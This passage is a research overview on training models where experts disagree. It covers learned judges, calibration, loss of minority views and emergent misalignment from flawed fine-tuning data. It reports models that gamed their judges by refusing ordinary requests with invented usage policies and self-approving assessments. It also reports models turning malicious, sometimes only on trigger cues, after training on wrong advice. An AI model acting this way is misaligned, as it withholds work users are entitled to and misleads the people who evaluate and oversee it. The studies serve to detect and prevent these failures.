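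The rewrites are good evidence that the judge isn't relying on particular wording, but they don't rule out cues that survive rewriting, such as how many points a critique makes or how generic those points are. They also couldn't reveal a bias in the ratings, because one expert supplied nearly all the ratings for both training and testing. If she undervalues a certain kind of argument, a judge that does the same will score better on the test.

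The researchers had not yet used the judge as a reward. Rejecting poor critiques is useful for cleaning data, but a model in training would probably soon stop writing obviously poor ones. The judge would then have to distinguish good arguments from slightly better ones, where it has improved less. Even if it judged critiques perfectly, there may be strong objections to A, B and C alike, and the model would still have to weigh them against one another.

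### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Developers who already have expert write-ups can try to infer a reward from them without collecting ratings. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, train two models against each other. One, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a trace came from an expert, and the other tries to write traces that pass as an expert's. The reward at each token is

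reward = ln D − ln(1 − D)

so a D of 0.9 earns 2.2, 0.5 earns nothing and 0.1 costs 2.2. This gives feedback at every step of the reasoning and can show where a trace goes wrong.

If the pooled experts give an answer with probability f and the model gives it with probability q, the best possible discriminator has D = f / (f + q), and the reward becomes ln(f/q). Suppose the model concludes C 10% of the time and the experts do so 20% of the time. The reward for C is then ln 2, or about 0.69, whether or not C is right. Every reward is zero once the model reproduces the experts' 50/30/20 split, so in the ideal case this method leads to the same mixture as SFT.

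In practice, a discriminator learns from limited data and may pick up what sound reasoning generally looks like. Fanconi and colleagues tested theirs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written steps. Traces with higher rewards were more likely to reach the right answer, and using the reward to choose among several traces improved accuracy, mainly for Llama models. Training on the reward was often competitive with SFT but sometimes worse when the model had one attempt, and reinforcement learning with checked answers did best. The expert's answer in GSM8K is meant to be the correct one, so reasoning that resembles the expert's is usually also right. This doesn't carry over to disputed questions, where reasoning can resemble an expert's and still be wrong.

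### Expert comments during training

Experts can also comment on a model's work while it trains. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use a cheap judge for most of the training and return to the expert at intervals:

1. The model trains on the judge's scores for a while.
2. The expert reviews a sample of its latest answers, with written comments and usually a score.
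3. The researchers update the judge with this feedback, and training continues.

The updates are necessary because of over-optimisation. At first, training on the judge's scores also raises the expert's scores. Later, the model finds answers that the judge overrates, and the expert's scores fall while the judge's keep rising.

In Ye and Benton's main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project, based on about 300 real project proposals. A copy of Haiku was the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. They also had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

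They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (score with the method − starting score) / (score with direct expert training − starting score)

In direct expert training, the expert scores every answer the model produces, around 100,000 in all. For the research plans, this raised the expert's score by 18 points, so a PGR of 50% would be a gain of 9 points. The table shows each method's PGR and how many times fewer expert reviews it used than direct training.

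| How the judge used the expert's feedback | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (the expert only decided when to stop) | 39% | 8% |
| As a scoring guide in its prompt | about 35%, 30 times fewer | up to 35%, 50 times fewer |
| As fine-tuning data | 100%, 10 times fewer | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer |

For the research plans, a judge given a written scoring guide did no better than the unassisted judge, but fine-tuning recovered the whole gap. The expert's comments seem to matter more than the scores. In the story-writing test, a judge trained only on the scores became over-optimised within 200 training steps after every update. A judge trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both.

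This may also be a problem for the LMCA judge, which learned from one number per critique. LMCA contains few written comments, and adding more would take more of the experts' time. Ye and Benton's method would also take a lot of their time. Even the lighter version of the Haiku experiment began with 3,000 expert reviews and added 1,500 at each update. If human experts spent 15 minutes on each review, the first 3,000 would take them 750 hours.

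A recovered gap of 100% means that Opus 4.5 rated the plans as highly as those from direct training. Nobody ran the experiments to see whether the plans were good. Each test also had only one expert, and Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model simplifies real expert preferences. Human reviewers of a research plan would sometimes contradict each other, and the developers would again have to decide whose comments to follow.

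### A model that learns to please its judge

A judge can agree well with experts on a fixed test and still be a poor guide for training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge, again in place of human experts. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Using about 164,000 examples, they trained two kinds of smaller judge. One gave a score immediately, and the other learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning to write out its own before scoring.

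After training, the gap between reasoning judges and judges that scored immediately was much narrower on a fixed test of agreement with the gold-standard judge. The gap reappeared when the researchers used the judges to train other models. When the judges scored immediately, the trained model's rewards kept rising, but its scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. Training with reasoning judges led to very high gold-standard scores.

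But the models got those high scores with bad answers. They had learned to refuse the request by claiming that it broke a usage policy, invent a policy that fitted the request, and add an assessment stating that the refusal was appropriate. The gold-standard judge rated these answers highly, even though its instructions included protections against answers designed to win high scores.

The trick also worked on a judge that played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 chooses the better answer, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. It ranked above much stronger models, such as o4-mini. Checking a trained model with a second, stronger judge is therefore not enough if both judges have the same weakness.

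The LMCA judge resembles the kind that failed first, since it gives a score immediately, and it learned from a few hundred examples. Its developers expect this kind of exploitation to be a major challenge. Having the judge reason before it scores might help, but Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges needed access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and LMCA has little comparable reasoning from its experts.

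A person reading the Llama model's answers would immediately recognize them as refusals. Flawed philosophical arguments are harder to spot. A model might learn to write critiques that claim there is a subtle mistake in the position text, and an expert would need to reread the text closely to see that the mistake isn't there. Regular checks by human experts are still the most direct safeguard, particularly if those experts come from different schools of thought and didn't supply the judge's training ratings. Developers can also limit the problem by using the judge only to choose among a few sampled arguments. The judge can still pick a bad one, but the model that wrote them hasn't been trained to score well with the judge.

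## How reliable the resulting model is

A model can learn to get higher scores from its judge without reasoning any better, so a high score alone doesn't show how far to trust the model. Other measures, such as the model's confidence and how often it agrees with an expert, are also hard to interpret when experts disagree.

### What a confidence of 50% means

A model that has learned the 100 experts' split gives A a probability of 50%. This is an estimate of the share of experts who would write A, and it may be far from the probability that A is true.

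If 50 experts choose A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C, a model that imitates them would report 50% for A, however likely A is to be right. Suppose that the three answers are equally likely at the outset, and that each expert gives the right answer half the time and each wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the experts err independently, each supporter A has beyond B's total doubles the odds of A over B, so A's 20 extra supporters make the odds 2^20, or about a million to one. If the experts instead belong to three schools of 50, 30 and 20, and everyone in a school gives the same answer, there are only three independent opinions, one for each answer, and A's probability is one third. If only the 30 who chose B saw the discharge letter, A may be almost certainly wrong.

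A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually sort a model's n answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b contains n_b answers. Take 100 cases on which the experts split 50/30/20, with the model giving the most popular answer each time at 50% confidence. If that answer is right in 90 cases, the calibration error is 0.40 and the model is underconfident. If it is right in 20 cases, the error is 0.30 and the model is overconfident. A model can therefore reproduce the experts perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

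If developers have enough cases with known outcomes, they can check how often the model is right when it reports 50% and show users that figure instead. The corrected figure is an average over past cases, so it will mislead users when a new dispute has a different cause from the old ones. When surgeons disagree about which risk matters more for a frail patient, there may be no fact for the probability to describe, and the number can then only mean the share of surgeons on each side.

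### How the minority view disappears

Near temperature 0, the model gives the experts' most common answer every time, so a user never learns that half of the experts disagreed with it. The minority views are still in the model's probabilities, and a developer can recover them by raising the temperature. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities, so raising the temperature afterwards may not recover the minority views.

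Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of this training:

new p(y) ∝ old p(y) × exp(β r(y))

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the reward for A is only 0.2 higher than for B and 0.3 higher than for C. At β = 10, the split of 50/30/20 becomes 91/7/2. At β = 20, A has 99%. A slight preference among the people who supply the feedback can therefore become near-certainty in the model.

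Dierking and colleagues also tested whether a model trained towards one view can still express the other when asked. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six such values. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data.

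As training continued, the models also got worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite side. They rarely refused outright, and in most failures they could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested view. Their ability to pick the opposite side's answer from a list declined before their ability to argue for that side in their own words. Further training only on identifying which answer matched a view restored much of what they had lost and mostly left their default answers unchanged.

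The experiment used a completely one-sided training signal and concerned cultural values, so it did not directly measure what happens with expert disputes. But it closely resembles taking a vote among the 100 experts and fine-tuning only on the winning answer, A. Developers who do this may assume that users can still ask the model for the best case for B, but these results suggest the model could become bad at making that case.

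Dierking and colleagues propose preventing this kind of collapse by choosing in advance how often each view should appear, then maximising reward within that limit. In their tests, the method raised reward on one cultural value while bringing the default answers on another closer to the chosen shares. The method doesn't determine what the shares should be, so a developer would still have to decide whether C should get 20%.

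### Measurements of confidence

Post-training can damage calibration even on questions with agreed answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests models on 22,267 factual queries before and after post-training. Expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. Before post-training, the models made high-confidence errors on only 0.2% to 0.5% of queries. Afterwards, they often gave invented answers a probability of 95% or more.

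Calibration is harder to study on disputed questions because it can only be measured against right answers, which these questions often lack. The closest substitutes test whether a model's confidence follows the experts' own confidence or their level of agreement. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about the climate. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could partly distinguish which claims experts consider settled. It chose the right confidence level 48.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.32), compared with 36.2% for non-expert people.

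Models seem less confident when people disagree, though the drop can be tiny. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compares three small models' stated confidence in scoring decisions for educational tests. Claude Haiku's confidence averaged 0.91 when the human raters were unanimous and 0.83 when they were split. Gemini Lite's averages were 0.99 and 0.98. If two raters give different scores, any answer has at most a 50% chance of matching a rater picked at random. A confidence of 0.83 would therefore be much too high as a forecast of agreement, but it could still be a fair estimate of the chance that the score is correct. It isn't possible to tell from the number alone which of the two the model is estimating.

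A single confidence cut-off for trusting a model can also fail. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) examines how models and people assign thematic labels to text. People agreed with 66% of the models' labels when the reported confidence was at least 0.9, and with 29% when it was below 0.7. But the overall correlation between confidence and agreement was only 0.197, and one model's reported confidence never exceeded 0.9, so a rule that accepted only labels above 0.9 would send all of that model's work to a human.

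Building larger models may not reliably improve predictions of disagreement. Ni and colleagues found that predictions of the majority label improved with model size in 87% of the settings they tested, but predictions of the split on closely divided items improved in only 57%.

### Consistency across runs and wordings

If experts split 50/30/20 among three conclusions and the model samples in the same proportions, two runs on the same case reach the same conclusion 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Five runs all agree about 3% of the time. A patient who asks again is likely to get a different answer, supported by different reasoning.

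Lowering the temperature makes the model's conclusions more consistent across repeated runs of one prompt, but more sensitive to small changes in wording. The model uses wording as a clue to which expert is writing. Suppose a reworded question contains a term that is twice as likely to appear in write-ups by experts who conclude B as in anyone else's. The probabilities shift from 50% A, 30% B and 20% C to about 38% A, 46% B and 15% C. At a temperature of 1, B gains 16 percentage points. Near 0, the model switches from always concluding A to always concluding B.

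*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) measured a related inconsistency using about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, social norms and unsolved scientific problems. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in different roles. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and could call a question debatable, but they were much more likely to take a side when they judged arguments for the two sides or took part in a debate. Even when answering directly, GPT-4o often picked a side if the prompt didn't offer a neutral option.

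Some of this change is reasonable. A judge can prefer the better-written of two arguments without changing its view of the question, and the judges seemed to respond to the quality of reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word answers, GPT-4o became extremely neutral and gave both sides very low scores, which suggests its verdicts depended more on the arguments than on a fixed preference for one answer. In debates, however, the judges tended to keep their initial stance regardless of which models were debating.

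The study shows that a model that gives balanced answers may not be balanced when it grades another model's answers. It doesn't show models moving between schools of thought, because the five models had not trained on a known panel of experts. To test the 100 experts' model directly, a developer could present one case in many wordings with the same clinical facts and count how often the conclusion changes. Different conclusions across runs may fairly reflect the experts when the question is contested, but a change caused by irrelevant wording is a fault on any question.

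### Agreement with experts as a test

The obvious way to evaluate the model is to compare its conclusions with an expert's. The table shows how three models would do on the running example when compared with one expert drawn at random.

| Model | Agreement with the expert | Accuracy if A is true | Accuracy if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concludes A | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Always concludes B | 30% | 0% | 100% |
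| Samples like the experts | 38% | 50% | 30% |

The agreement score does not depend on which answer is true. Of the three models, the one that always gives the most popular answer scores highest, and the one that correctly concludes B scores lowest.

Two different experts agree with each other 37% of the time. A model that always gives conclusion A agrees with an expert 50% of the time, even though it may have no more expertise than any of them. Its rate is higher because it leaves out the variation between individuals. That variation includes slips, which are worth removing, but also correct minority opinions.

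Something similar may explain a result in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays. On a measure of calibration error, the distribution of levels that human raters gave differed from the reference levels by 0.19, compared with 0.08 for three of the four types of model. The study warns against reading this as superhuman performance. The models also tended to fail on essays that people disagreed about, which are also the essays whose reference level is least certain. Raters gave identical scores 78% of the time on essays that all four types of model scored correctly, and 63% of the time on those that all four got wrong.

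A fairer comparison holds out each expert in turn and scores both that expert and the model against the remaining experts, so that no expert is tested against a standard that includes their own answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this design, which requires several separate opinions on every case. Only 78 of the 716 publicly available cases with labels from three dermatologists met all the requirements, partly because the data don't always show which dermatologist made which diagnosis. Those 78 were harder than the otherwise suitable cases that the study excluded. Holding out an expert also doesn't solve the main problem, because a model that gives the most popular answer still has an advantage over an individual.

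### How far two groups of physicians agree

Evaluators often grade a long answer against a list of criteria instead of checking only its conclusion. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. To see whether physicians apply the criteria the same way, the team had two separate groups, one of 90 physicians and one of 45, grade 11 models' answers to 250 cases, giving 82,500 matched decisions.

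The team measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which counts both kinds of decision equally. Agreement averaged 0.772 across the 11 models, ranging from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. It fell below 0.6 on 28% of the cases for Kimi K2.5, compared with about 6% for the top three models. Many of the disputed answers were broadly plausible but only hinted at something, such as when to seek emergency care, and one physician might accept the hint while another requires a clear statement.

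The range across models may also reflect differences between graders. For Kimi K2.5, 12 physicians from the larger group and 5 from the smaller one annotated the answers. For DeepSeek V3.2, 16 from the larger group and 31 from the smaller one did. The larger group was mostly residents and the smaller one mostly attending physicians, who are more senior, so experience may account for some of the disagreement.

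Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions about answers from 12 other models. On the 82,500 decisions, the fine-tuned judge's macro-F1 averaged 0.826 against the two groups, higher than the groups' agreement with each other. The judge may have learned what most physicians would decide, including any mistakes they share, without copying individual physicians' slips. The training and test answers came from different models but not necessarily from different cases, so the judge may also have learned how these physicians read particular criteria.

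Models also scored higher than humans on this benchmark. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met 34% of the criteria on average. The models' answers met between 39.6% and 52.1%, even though their main grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the physicians. But the criteria reward explicit coverage, so a physician who writes briefly loses points for leaving out what a colleague would take for granted. Every criterion also has equal weight, with no extra penalty for unsafe advice, so an answer could score well despite making the mistake that matters most to the patient.

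### Scoring against an uncertain answer

Evaluators can include their uncertainty about the reference answer in the score instead of choosing a single answer. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two sources of this uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from imperfect labelling, and training annotators better or adding more of them can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from missing information, so more opinions won't remove it. For example, a photograph may not contain enough detail to identify a skin condition.

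Their method has three steps:

1. A statistical model takes the experts' answers and generates many plausible versions of how likely each answer is. A reliability setting determines how closely these versions follow the observed shares.
2. In each version, the likeliest answer serves as the correct one.
3. The evaluated model's score is the share of versions in which its answer is correct, averaged over all cases.

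Suppose the reliability setting treats the 50/30/20 split as ten independent opinions. Under one of the statistical models that Stutz and colleagues use, A leads in 72% of the versions, B in 20% and C in 8%, so a model that always concludes A scores 72%. If the setting treats the split as 100 independent opinions, A leads in about 99% of the versions. A conventional test against the most popular answer would give the model 100% in both cases.

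The assumed level of trust in the annotators matters a great deal when experts belong to schools of thought, because 100 experts may provide only a handful of independent opinions. The right level is usually unknown, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of levels to show how much a conclusion depends on that trust.

Researchers applied the method to a system that chooses among 419 skin conditions. In one case, six dermatologists gave ranked lists of possible diagnoses, and the two leading candidates were hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier's top three guesses included hemangioma but not melanoma. It scored 70% under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second classifier included both conditions and scored 100% and 99%. If hemangioma had been the only answer counted as correct, the two classifiers would have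 looked equally good.

In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading diagnosis was significantly uncertain. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the plausible versions, enough to change which classifier a developer would choose. The classifiers did far worse when they had to identify the full set of two or three leading diagnoses, and their ranking changed too.

The method still relies entirely on the experts' answers. Adding annotators eventually removes uncertainty about which answer is most popular, but that answer may be a mistake the experts share. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited annotations would not guarantee that the method recovers the true probabilities, because their assumptions about how annotators answer may be wrong.

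### Wrong advice and behaviour on other subjects

Evaluations usually test a model on the subject it trained on, but wrong training data can also change its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on wrong professional advice can have the same effect.

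Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts on other matters. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on wrong advice often gave such answers. For example, one trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

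The share of wrong data needed to cause misalignment varied. In datasets of a fixed size, 25% was enough when the wrong data was subtly incorrect health advice, while insecure code caused mild misalignment at 75%. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time, but they saw noticeable moral misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. They saw none in coding. They describe the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data on the quality of professional answers as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another.

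The two studies used different tests of misalignment, so neither threshold is a safe limit. Wang and colleagues also found an internal sign of misalignment when only 5% of the data was wrong, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests.

A model can also pass a general test and fail in a narrower setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of harmful recipes and very similar harmless ones. The harmless recipes suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt contained a cue related to the harmful recipes, such as a mention of a fishing trip. If one specialty's write-ups caused a problem, a test on general questions could miss it.

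Correcting bad data may work better than deleting it. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with corrected ones reduced misalignment by about a third and improved the model's answers to new medical questions. Deleting the same quarter had little measurable effect. Three quarters of the bad advice remained in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show what a thorough clean-up would do. Misalignment can also be reduced after training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

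### Deliberate errors and honest mistakes

Of the 100 experts' write-ups, half are wrong if A is true, and 70% are wrong if B is true. Both shares exceed the 25% that was enough for health advice. If honest mistakes had the same effect as deliberate ones, pooling experts on disputed cases could routinely produce malicious models.

The probable cause of emergent misalignment suggests that experts' honest mistakes don't produce it. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that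 fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they are more likely to give it. On this account, the model infers the writer's intentions from the text, much as it infers an expert's school from the wording, and a physician's misreading of a dose is little evidence of wanting to hurt anyone.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people. They saw broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. This is encouraging, but the text was not a collection of expert errors. The result for subtly wrong advice is discouraging, because those answers look more like real professional mistakes and did at least as much harm as the obviously wrong ones. However, a model instructed to be wrong every time wrote them, and they may have contained signs of those instructions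 that real mistakes lack.

Honest mistakes could also spread beyond the topics the experts wrote about. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites a finding that models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reason as if they were living in it, even on other subjects. If many of the experts learned from the same outdated textbook, a model might give outdated advice on conditions none of them covered, without any sign of malice.

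Researchers could compare honest and deliberate errors directly by fine-tuning one model on write-ups containing physicians' real mistakes and another on deliberate errors about the same patients, keeping the share of wrong answers equal. Testing both models on unrelated questions would show how much the intention behind an error matters and whether the thresholds found with deliberately bad advice apply to real experts.
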